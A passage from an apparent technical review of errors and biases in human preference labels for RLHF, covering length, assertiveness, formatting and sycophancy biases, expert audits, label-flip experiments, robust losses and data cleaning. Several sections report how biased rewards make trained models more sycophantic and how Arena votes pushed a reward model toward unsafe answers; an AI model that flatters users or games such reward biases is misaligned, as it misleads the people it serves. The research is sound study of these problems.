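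0.92² × 0.08 / (0.92² × 0.08 + 0.32² × 0.68) = 49%

A two-to-one vote for the longer answer is therefore no better than a coin toss. If two of the three pick the shorter answer, the same calculation gives a 96% chance that they are right, because these labelers rarely pick the shorter one by mistake.

Three labelers per pair are just enough to estimate these rates. Their choices can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: two error rates for each labeler and the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven numbers, so checking the model's assumptions requires at least a fourth labeler. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so it would need new labels before this method could be used.

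The assumption most likely to fail is that labelers' errors are independent given the correct answer. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which labelers had to mark names in text and tended to miss the same difficult ones. In the model, such agreement counts as evidence that the labelers are right. If most labelers mistakenly prefer the same fluent but false answers, the model's estimates will favor those answers too.

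Assuming that labelers make mistakes independently may also give a careful labeler a bad score when hurried colleagues share the same errors. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients who each took five tests for a disease. In one scenario, four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth, a laboratory culture, made its mistakes independently and gave a false positive only 1% of the time. A model that assumed independence overestimated the culture's false positive rate, presumably because it treated some infections found only by the culture as false positives. Its 95% intervals for this rate contained the true value in just 8% of simulations.

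A model that allowed for the blood tests' shared mistakes did much better, with intervals that contained the true value 97% of the time. But the researchers had specified which tests might be related and which one was independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that this information should ideally come from knowledge of how the tests work. For preference pairs, the closest equivalent to a laboratory culture is a check that good style can't affect, such as running the code in both answers, but such checks exist only for some prompts.

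The results were worse still when Keddie and colleagues treated one imperfect test, the culture, as always correct. The model's estimates of how often the blood tests correctly came back negative for healthy patients were 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and its intervals for that rate never contained the true value. Auditors make the same assumption about experts when they count every disagreement as the labeler's error. Modeling the experts as fallible is better, but it won't reveal a bias that all the experts and labelers share.

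### Changing one feature

An experiment can detect a bias that labelers share without anyone knowing which answer is better. Researchers rewrite an answer to make the same claims in more words. Half of the labelers, chosen at random, compare the original with a rival answer, and the other half compare the longer version with the same rival. Suppose each group has 500 people, and the original wins 40% of the time while the longer version wins 52%. The difference is 12 points, with a standard error of about three. Because both versions make the same claims, the extra words must be responsible. Researchers can test other features the same way, and one group has published such an experiment on assertiveness.

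The regression can't guarantee that it has separated the effect of length from that of thoroughness. Long answers in a real dataset may also be more thorough, and the measured features and the expert's verdict may not fully capture that. The experiment is designed to avoid this problem by comparing two equally thorough versions of an answer, but such versions are hard to write. Extra words can make an answer clearer or obscure its main point, and removing "I think" turns a guess into a claim that may be false. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study should check that each rewrite still means the same thing.

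The 12 points measure how strongly length affects choices between these particular answers. Even with a perfect rewrite, they aren't an error rate, and they don't identify which labels in an existing dataset are wrong. They also don't show that labelers are making a mistake, because some people may find a fuller explanation easier to follow. The case for calling the effect a bias is stronger if the instructions told labelers to ignore length, or if labelers say afterwards that the extra words added nothing. The experiment can test only the features that researchers think to change.

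A related technique is to damage an answer on purpose, so that the correct judgment is known in advance. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures whether language models overrate their own answers, used this technique to check the human scores it relied on for comparison. The researchers planted altered answers that deserved low scores on particular qualities, and removed labelers who repeatedly missed them. A more experienced team also scored a random 210 answers, and the labelers' accuracy against this team averaged 91%. If both teams favored confident prose, the 91% would not reveal it, but a planted answer that was confident and wrong could.

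Experts can take these tests too. Suppose padding an answer raises its win rate among labelers by 12 points. If padding has no effect on the experts' choices, those choices are a reasonable standard for measuring length bias. If it raises the win rate among experts by 12 points as well, an audit by those experts will find too few mistakes in favour of long answers, however many pairs they judge.

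## The directions found in human labels

OpenAI's early labelers rewarded copied text, and researchers have since looked for other features that sway people's choices, mainly assertiveness, length, formatting and agreement with the user. To show that such a preference leads to errors, researchers need an independent standard, such as a careful fact check or faults they inserted themselves, and few studies have one. The two that most directly compare ordinary judges with experts are both from 2023.

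### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked five language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They varied the tone of the answers by adding an instruction to sound cautious and unsure, to sound authoritative, to use simple language or to use complex language. The crowdworkers who judged the 1,500 answers didn't see these instructions.

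One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for faults such as factual errors and repetition. Their guidelines told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. About four people marked each answer, and the majority decided. A change of tone might also change how many errors an answer really contained, so the three researchers acted as the experts and marked 300 answers themselves for each kind of fault. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

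| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Gap in points (from unrounded rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | −16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | −5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | −22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | −19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | −14.3 |

Crowdworkers marked errors in cautious answers three times as often as in assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many errors in the cautious answers. Even if all the crowdworkers' marks were correct, they caught at most 9% of the errors in assertive answers, 21% in ordinary answers and 57% in cautious ones. Majority voting explains part of these low figures. If four people each have a 30% chance of spotting an error, and a tied vote counts as half a detection, the group finds only about 22% of the errors.

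The researchers' rates are based on at most 60 answers per style. The gap between their rates and the crowdworkers' is 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a standard error of roughly 8, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The six-point difference between assertive and ordinary answers could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could have guessed from an answer's tone which instruction had produced it. They acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased.

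Complex language may have made crowdworkers miss repetition, which they found in 3% of the complex answers and the researchers found in 15%. It didn't make crowdworkers miss more factual errors.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though a correct statement is still correct when it answers the wrong question. A bad overall impression apparently made them doubt the details, and a confident tone may make them trust the details.

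These crowdworkers marked faults rather than choosing between answers. A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a third group found the answers. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply seem more assertive. The study gives good reason to expect that some preference labels favour confident false answers, but it doesn't measure how common such labels are.

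### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately included factual errors in some answers, so they knew which ones were wrong. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, varying the factual errors, quality of English and length (about 50 or 100 words), and revised the answers that didn't follow the instructions. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

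Pairing every version with every other, in both orders, produced 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, the main source of labelers for HH-RLHF, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the questions' subjects. They received the same instructions as the crowdworkers.

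Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate, with a tie counting as half a win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. Five of the 12 versions show the main results:

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
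|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, one minor error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 |

A long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time among crowdworkers, but only 31% of the time among experts. With just one minor error, such as an invented name, the long answer would win about 65% of the time in both groups. That may not be a mistake, because the extra detail could matter more than the invented name, and Wu and Aji say the criteria included level of detail. The experts' figures are rough, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

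In a second round, judges rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, crowdworkers' judgments produced Elo ratings of 955 for the short answers with major errors and 963 for the short correct ones, which is practically a tie. Experts' judgments produced ratings of 787 and 1040, which means experts would pick the correct answer about 81% of the time.

Length affected even the accuracy ratings. The long and short correct answers contained no factual errors, so they should have scored the same for accuracy. Yet crowdworkers rated the long ones at 1056 and the short ones at 963, and experts rated them at 1180 and 1040. By the factual standard, this is a bias towards length, and it was at least as strong among experts as among crowdworkers. Wu and Aji found that experts favored length even more when rating helpfulness (1208 against 979), but that preference is harder to call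 an error.

### Lawyers and longer answers

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with prompts asking for intermediate, good or excellent quality. The lawyers preferred the answer written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers might have been responding to length.

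In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent answer and had the model write a new lower-quality answer, longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old one had been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% on the matching original pairs, a drop of 26.7 points (95% interval 11 to 41).

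Yang and colleagues split the original result into a part due to length (L) and a part due to everything else (Q), assuming that the reversal changed only the sign of L:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives an L of 13.3 points and a Q of 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage. The assumption is doubtful, however, because a model that has to write a longer legal memo may include more useful analysis, making the new answer better as well as longer. Yang and colleagues say that their figures don't distinguish a length bias from a real difference in substance. Padding the old answer without adding content would have been a cleaner test.

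A larger difference in length didn't make the lawyers more likely to pick the longer answer. In the original comparisons, they preferred the better (and nearly always longer) answer 64% of the time when the lengths were closest and 66% when they were furthest apart. In *Cheems* (2025), which covers Chinese-language data, people had a weak tendency to favour the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. Hosking's crowdworkers also gave higher scores to longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. A regression that gives length a single weight, like the test for leaning errors, would average over these opposite effects and could underestimate both.

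Labelers prefer the longer answer more often in some datasets than in others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several datasets in which people tended to choose the longer answer, while *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Neither finding shows how often the longer answer was better.

### Length and flattery in HH-RLHF

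Confirmed mistakes are better evidence, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* also searches for them in HH-RLHF's original labels, using the same method as in its test with altered labels. The researchers first used a validation set in which the better answer was always concise, so that the method would flag labels favouring long answers. They took the 100 labels that appeared most harmful and another 100 at random. They then repeated this with a validation set that favoured objective answers over sycophantic ones.

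Four people, two of whom co-wrote the study, judged which answer was more helpful and honest. They didn't see the original labels, the answers were in random order, and they could call a tie.

| Sample of 100 pairs | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, length experiment | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, sycophancy experiment | 33 | 59 | 8 |

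In one pair flagged for length, a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen answer gives elaborate directions for finding a jump-start through an app, which wouldn't open the door. The shorter, rejected answer suggests calling the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

The flagged labels were wrong far more often than the random ones, so some errors in HH-RLHF do favour long or sycophantic answers. This doesn't show that the errors favour such answers overall, because the researchers looked specifically for labels that did. To show that, they would also have to flag labels that favour short answers and check how many are wrong, or report how many of the 13 mistakes in the random sample favoured the longer answer.

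The random samples also provide a second outside estimate of HH-RLHF's error rate, in addition to the one from Yeh's lab members. Both samples come from the helpfulness data, but sampling error gives a range of about 8% to 21% for the first and 25% to 43% for the second. The first is consistent with the 9% to 18% derived from Yeh's study, and the second is well above it. The two samples may differ because the experiments used different training sets, which may have varied in difficulty, or because judges who knew they were in a study of flattery objected to more of it.

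Sycophancy is harder to judge than length, because warmth and agreement can be part of a good answer. In one flagged pair, a user says they checked a fact and the assistant was right. The chosen reply thanks them effusively, and the rejected one politely moves on. The crowdworker who wrote the user's message may have enjoyed the thanks, so a judge who prefers the rejected reply is partly expressing a different taste.

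Most other evidence on sycophancy lacks a standard for deciding which labels are wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a 2023 analysis of existing human preferences in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists such agreement among the features that best predict human preference. But an honest answer also agrees with the user when the user is right, so identifying the labels that rewarded flattery requires checking the user's claim.

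### Finding features without choosing them first

All of these studies began with a feature that the researchers already suspected. Movva and colleagues, by contrast, left the choice of features to a neural network. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a description of how the two differ.
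2. The network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to reconstruct this difference. Because it can use only about four features for a typical pair, each feature tends to capture a single recognisable contrast, such as whether an answer uses emojis.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the contrast in words. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the results match its values well enough.
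4. A regression on the labels estimates each feature's effect, controlling for length.

The labels aren't used until the fourth step. The first three steps show which preferences a dataset can measure. For example, if every answer is formal, labelers can't express a preference between formal and informal answers.

With so few features per pair, the method still achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also matched labelers' own explanations fairly well. Labelers had written reasons for their choices in 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a dataset about personal and social values. Their reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive ones.

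The seven datasets were Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the Reddit comments in SHP, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. The table gives some of the larger effects. A change of −31 points means that the answer with the feature wins about 34% of the time and the other answer 66%.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
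| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | States definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Reddit (SHP) | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
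| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 points |

Formatting has one of the clearest effects, both in the Arena result and in Community Alignment, where labelers chose answers 48 points less often when they were written in paragraphs instead of bullet points. The other preferences often conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit's readers liked answers that took a critical stance, whereas Community Alignment's labelers disliked them. Labelers therefore don't prefer agreeable answers in every dataset, and a developer who mixes these datasets trains on contradictory labels.

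These directions show what labelers preferred, and calling any of them an error requires a stated standard. For example, the HH-RLHF labelers who rejected "I don't know" were right if the other answer was correct and wrong if it was made up. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their method is a good way to find features that someone then needs to check.

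### Votes against refusals

On Arena, voters' strongest preference was against refusals. In the pairs where refusal was most pronounced, Movva and colleagues found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. Voters also disliked answers that avoided sexual descriptions, by 14 points.

Most of these votes probably match what the voter wanted, since people who ask for something usually prefer to get it. Many are wrong under a developer's safety policy, but Chatbot Arena never told voters to apply one, so it would be unfair to call the voters careless. The labels are still unsuitable for training a model that should refuse such requests.

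The researchers tested the effect of reversing these votes. They trained a small reward model on the Arena data and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it systematically preferred unsafe answers. Then they swapped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. With 1,000 swaps, the safety score rose to 46.2%. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction-following, didn't change by more than sampling error.

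The result is strong evidence that a small number of identifiable votes caused much of the damage to the model's safety score. It doesn't show that all 1,000 votes were mistakes, because nobody judged the pairs again. The researchers chose which votes to swap by feature and measured success on a benchmark that rewards refusing unsafe requests, so the score could rise even if some of the original votes were right.

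The same swaps also changed Arena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50. The disagreements in Jha's study left the ranking of models unchanged, but votes against refusals don't cancel out that way, because they mainly lower the scores of the models that refuse most.

### Raters under strain

Working conditions could also bias labels in one direction. In their audit framework, published in September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who see a lot of distressing material may start to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. This might help explain why people rate harmful prompts inconsistently, but the hypothesis is untested. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they cite no direct measurements of people who label preference pairs.

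The paper includes a simple calculation of how large the effect might be:

observed preference = normal preference + f × δ

Here f is the share of labels that come from raters under strain, and δ is how much the strain changes their choices. In one of the paper's illustrations, strained raters provide 20% of the labels and choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than usual. If people normally choose it half the time, 53% of the labels in the finished dataset would favor it. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the extra three points.

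An effect of this size would be hard to detect from outside the company. Even if the labels were independent, an outsider would need about 4,300 from each of two datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 53%, and the datasets would have to be alike in every other way. A company that knew which raters were under strain could compare them directly with the others. The difference would then be 15 points, and about 170 labels from each group would be enough.

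The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that the more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer validating answers. Testing it requires companies' private records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a pilot study with public models, in which three versions of Tulu 3 would each answer 200 prompts five times. The pilot would test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable, but not whether strained raters had caused any of that language. The preference labels for one of the three versions also came partly from GPT-4o.

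### Effects and standards compared

Experts clearly share some of the preference for length, but nobody appears to have tested whether they share most of the other preferences:

| Feature | Standard | Size of the effect | Do experts share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone (Hosking and colleagues) | Researchers' own fact check | Crowdworkers caught at most 9% of factual errors in assertive answers and 57% in cautious ones | Unknown, since the researchers' marks were the standard |
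| Length despite major errors (Wu and Aji) | Planted errors | Among crowdworkers, the long wrong answer beats the short correct one 58% of the time | Mostly not (31%) |
| Length despite one minor error (Wu and Aji) | Planted errors | The long answer wins about 65% of the time | Yes, about equally |
| Length in legal work (Yang and colleagues) | Intended quality | Preference for the better answer fell from 70% to 44% when the other was longer | Yes, the judges were lawyers |
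| Length in HH-RLHF (*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*) | Blind re-annotation by four people | 47 of 100 flagged labels wrong, against 13 of 100 random ones | Not tested |
| Sycophancy in HH-RLHF (*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*) | Blind re-annotation by four people | 55 of 100 flagged labels wrong, against 33 of 100 random ones | Not tested |
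| Headings, lists and bold text on Arena (Movva and colleagues) | None | +19 points | Not tested |
| Uncertainty in HH-RLHF (Movva and colleagues) | None | −14 points | Not tested |
| Refusals on Arena (Movva and colleagues) | Safety benchmark, for the swapped labels only | −31 points | Not tested |
| Comforting answers, if raters are under strain (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) | None | Not measured | Not tested |

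## What random and directional errors do to a reward model

Random errors weaken the evidence that one answer is better than another, but a reward model with enough data can still rank the two correctly. Directional errors can reverse the ranking, and more data with the same errors makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Most experiments with deliberately damaged labels have tested random errors.

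### Random flips

Suppose labelers who made no mistakes would choose answer A over answer B with probability P, and misclicks then reverse a share e of the labels. A label favours A when the labeler preferred A and didn't misclick, or preferred B and did:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If each label is flipped at random with probability e = 0.2, an 80% preference for A becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68%. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, a factor of 1 − 2e. A keeps its majority as long as e is below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it they favour the wrong answer. This applies to each pair separately, so errors can be more common on hard pairs without changing any majority, provided e stays below one half on every pair.

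Flipped labels shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones, because even a perfect answer can't win more than 80% of its comparisons when 20% of labels are flipped. At that rate, a gap of 1 becomes 0.57 and a gap of 3 becomes 1.22.

A smaller lead also takes more labels to detect. For close pairs, a flip rate of e multiplies the number needed by 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 at a 20% flip rate and 25 at 40%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 labels drawn at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless choice. The scaling trend found without noise held up, though the fit was slightly looser. The researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

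### Directional errors

Now suppose the errors lean towards length, as in the earlier example with 200 mistakes. Labelers who would have chosen the shorter answer switch to the longer one 32% of the time, and switch the other way only 8% of the time. The average of the two rates is still 20%, but the formula gains a term:

P(label favours A) = e + (1 − 2e)P ± d

Here e is the average of the two rates, and d is half the difference between them, or 0.12. The sign is plus if A is the longer answer and minus if it is the shorter one.

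Take a pair in which labelers without errors would choose the shorter answer 60% of the time:

| Errors | Labels favouring the shorter answer | 95% range with 100 labels | 95% range with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50–70% | 59–61% |
| Random, 20% | 56% | 46–66% | 55–57% |
| Leaning towards length | 44% | 34–54% | 43–45% |

In the last row, 100 labels leave some doubt about which answer wins, but 10,000 labels clearly and wrongly favor the longer one. A reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so 10,000 pairs with one label each have the same effect. Under these errors, a shorter answer keeps its majority only if it would have won more than 70% of the time without them.

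When two answers are equally good, the longer one now wins 62% of the time, so the best-fitting reward model gives it a bonus of about 0.49. Reinforcement learning can turn a bonus of that size into a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how this happens when labelers favour answers that agree with the user. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here e is about 2.718, r is the reward model's score, and β is larger when training lets the model move further from its original version.

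Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its answers, and the reward model gives those answers a bonus of 0.49 but otherwise scores all answers equally. The share of answers that endorse the claim rises to 41% when β is 1 and to 83% when β is 5. Because real answers also differ in other ways, Shapira and colleagues give a more general condition: agreement increases if it correlates positively with e^(βr) among the original model's answers. At high β, a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can meet this condition even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

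### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Chatbot Arena votes. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept 92% to 95% of their peak accuracy on UltraFeedback and the Arena votes, 85% to 94% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 79% to 93% on HH-RLHF.

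These percentages understate the damage because guessing is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, a model reduced to guessing would still keep 71% of it. A model that kept 79% would be 55% accurate, so its advantage over guessing would have fallen from 20 percentage points to about 5.

Accuracy also depends only on which answer has the higher score. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula predicts. The shift was faster for HH-RLHF and the Arena votes than for the other two datasets, and they suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more errors to begin with.

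*Aligning to Illusions* includes a similar experiment on HH-RLHF that also measured the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 4.5 points, but flipping about 16% was enough to halve its average score gap. For a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at 33%. The formula predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and about 15% for a pair with a gap of 3. Only the smaller model falls within that range, so the gap must also depend on the model or how it was trained.

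The random flips also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels contained no information, but the model tended to rank longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). The flips didn't favour long answers, so this tendency must have come from the model or the training procedure.

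The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing every label in the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing every label in the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Reversing the closest pairs changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% for the same number of random reversals. Real mistakes probably cluster among close pairs, but labelers are unlikely to get every close pair wrong.

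A different kind of noise appears in work by Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, whose labels have seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with a level drawn at random. Three of the seven levels are on the opposite side from any given preference, so only about 43% of the replacements reverse a choice. The middle column below estimates this from the share replaced:

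| Labels replaced | Choices reversed | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 |

Replacing 75% of the labels with random ones weakens the signal about as much as flipping 37.5% of them, because a quarter of the labels are untouched and the random ones favour neither answer on average.

The same researchers tested what they call "systematic shift" noise, which moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. The score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when they shifted every label. Despite the name, these errors are random in direction. A slight preference may become a tie, and a tie may become a slight preference for either answer, but no preference is reversed and no kind of answer benefits. To imitate a length bias, the researchers would have had to move every label towards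 the longer answer. Their result shows that a reward model can still score well when labels are imprecise about how much better an answer is. It doesn't show what happens when labelers consistently favour the wrong answer for the same reason.

### Why robustness to flips says little about real errors

Artificial label flips leave out the errors that can reverse a ranking. They are also added to labels that already contain mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, but the 63% agreement behind that estimate is compatible with a much wider range. In another part of the study, 50 people recruited online agreed with the original labels 56% of the time. They weren't experts, and the pairs had been selected partly by length, so this result doesn't give the dataset's error rate either.

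Accuracy also doesn't reveal directional errors, because the test labels usually have the same biases as the training labels. In the pair where 44% of labels favour the shorter answer, a reward model that wrongly prefers the longer one will match 56% of the test labels. Correcting that bias would lower the model's measured accuracy on that pair to 44%.

Hauptvogel and colleagues tested a rule that picks the longer answer and abstains when the difference in length isn't informative. Where it made a choice, it matched 52% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 70% of those in MT-Bench, so a reward model could look quite good on MT-Bench after learning little except length. The researchers also used rules about length, readability and tone to label new pairs. These rules don't measure whether a long answer is correct, so many of their mistakes must favour the same features, but adding the pairs still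 improved the measured performance of reward models trained on small datasets.

A reward model's accuracy may also poorly predict the performance of the language model it trains. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu et al.) cites a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can lower the trained model's win rate by 30%, a much larger effect than you would expect from the accuracy figures.

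### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Some training methods correct for errors by changing the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. The simplest assume that every label has the same known chance of being wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimization:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(label) − e × L(swapped label)] / (1 − 2e)

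L(label) is the ordinary penalty for the label as recorded, and L(swapped label) is the penalty for the opposite label. In the example from the start, where a model scored A one point above B, the penalties were 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. With an error rate of 20%, the corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If A is the right choice, 80% of labels get the first penalty and 20% get the second, for an average of 0.31, the same as with perfect labels.

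The correction works only on average, and it becomes unstable as e approaches one half, where the formula divides by zero. It also requires an estimate of e. The guide suggests that e is between 5% and 20% in most real datasets, but some estimates for HH-RLHF are higher.

Symmetric losses avoid the need to estimate the error rate, e. For these losses, L(label) + L(swapped label) always equals a constant, c. If labels are flipped at random, the expected loss is (1 − 2e) × L(correct label) + e × c. The first term is the loss for correct labels, scaled down, and the second is constant, so the same model minimises the expected loss at any error rate below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) includes a test with pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit is better and the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. The flips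 did not depend on how the digits looked.

Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate error rate for each pair:

loss = −log[(1 − eᵢ)p + eᵢ(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference, and the expression in brackets is the flip formula with a separate rate eᵢ for each pair i. A logistic regression estimates eᵢ from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their text is, and the gap between their scores. A pair with an estimated rate of 50% has no effect on training, and one with a higher rate pushes the model towards the opposite preference.

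With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way picked the right answer in 71% of test pairs, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO and 48% for robust DPO. But the researchers had used a similar regression to choose which labels to flip, so the test suited their method. With the labels unaltered, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO, and when a language model judged the two methods' answers, their win rates were nearly equal (66.9% and 67.0%).

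No loss can remove a directional error using the biased labels alone. Suppose all labelers add the same bonus for length to their judgment of an answer. Unbiased labelers who really valued length that much would produce the same pattern of labels, so no amount of data could distinguish the two groups. Some robust losses could make the error worse. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) describes "redescending" losses, which reduce a label's influence when it strongly conflicts with what the model has learned. If most labelers favour length, the labels that lose influence may be the correct ones.

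An expert audit can supply the missing information. Suppose experts find that labelers reject the shorter answer 32% of the time when it is better, and the longer answer 8% of the time when it is better. For the pair in which 44% of labels favour the shorter answer, solving the formula for P gives a corrected preference of (0.44 − 0.08) / 0.6 = 60%. An audit that reports only the 20% average isn't enough, because the correction needs both error rates.

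### Whether cleaning helps

The alternative is to clean the data before training. *Clean First, Align Later* benchmarks 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For each method and dataset, the researchers trained one Llama-3-8B model on the cleaned data and another on the original data. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 200 prompts, and a separate reward model scored the answers.

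Removing a pair when more than half of six reward models disagreed with its label gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead did worse, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the average reward fell from 6.3 with the original data to 3.2. The researchers explain that swapping can't help when both answers are bad, and introduces a mistake when the original label was right. They also read 50 of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them.

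The table compares these results with the cleaning studies described earlier:

| Study and treatment | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-Clean, adjusting data by reward models' votes | HH-RLHF | Wins or ties, judged by GPT-4 | 77% |
| *RLTHF*, swapping labels that a reward model opposes | HH-RLHF | Win rate, judged by Claude | 51.0% to 55.7% |
| *RLTHF*, same treatment | TL;DR | Win rate, judged by Claude | 59.4% to 60.2% |
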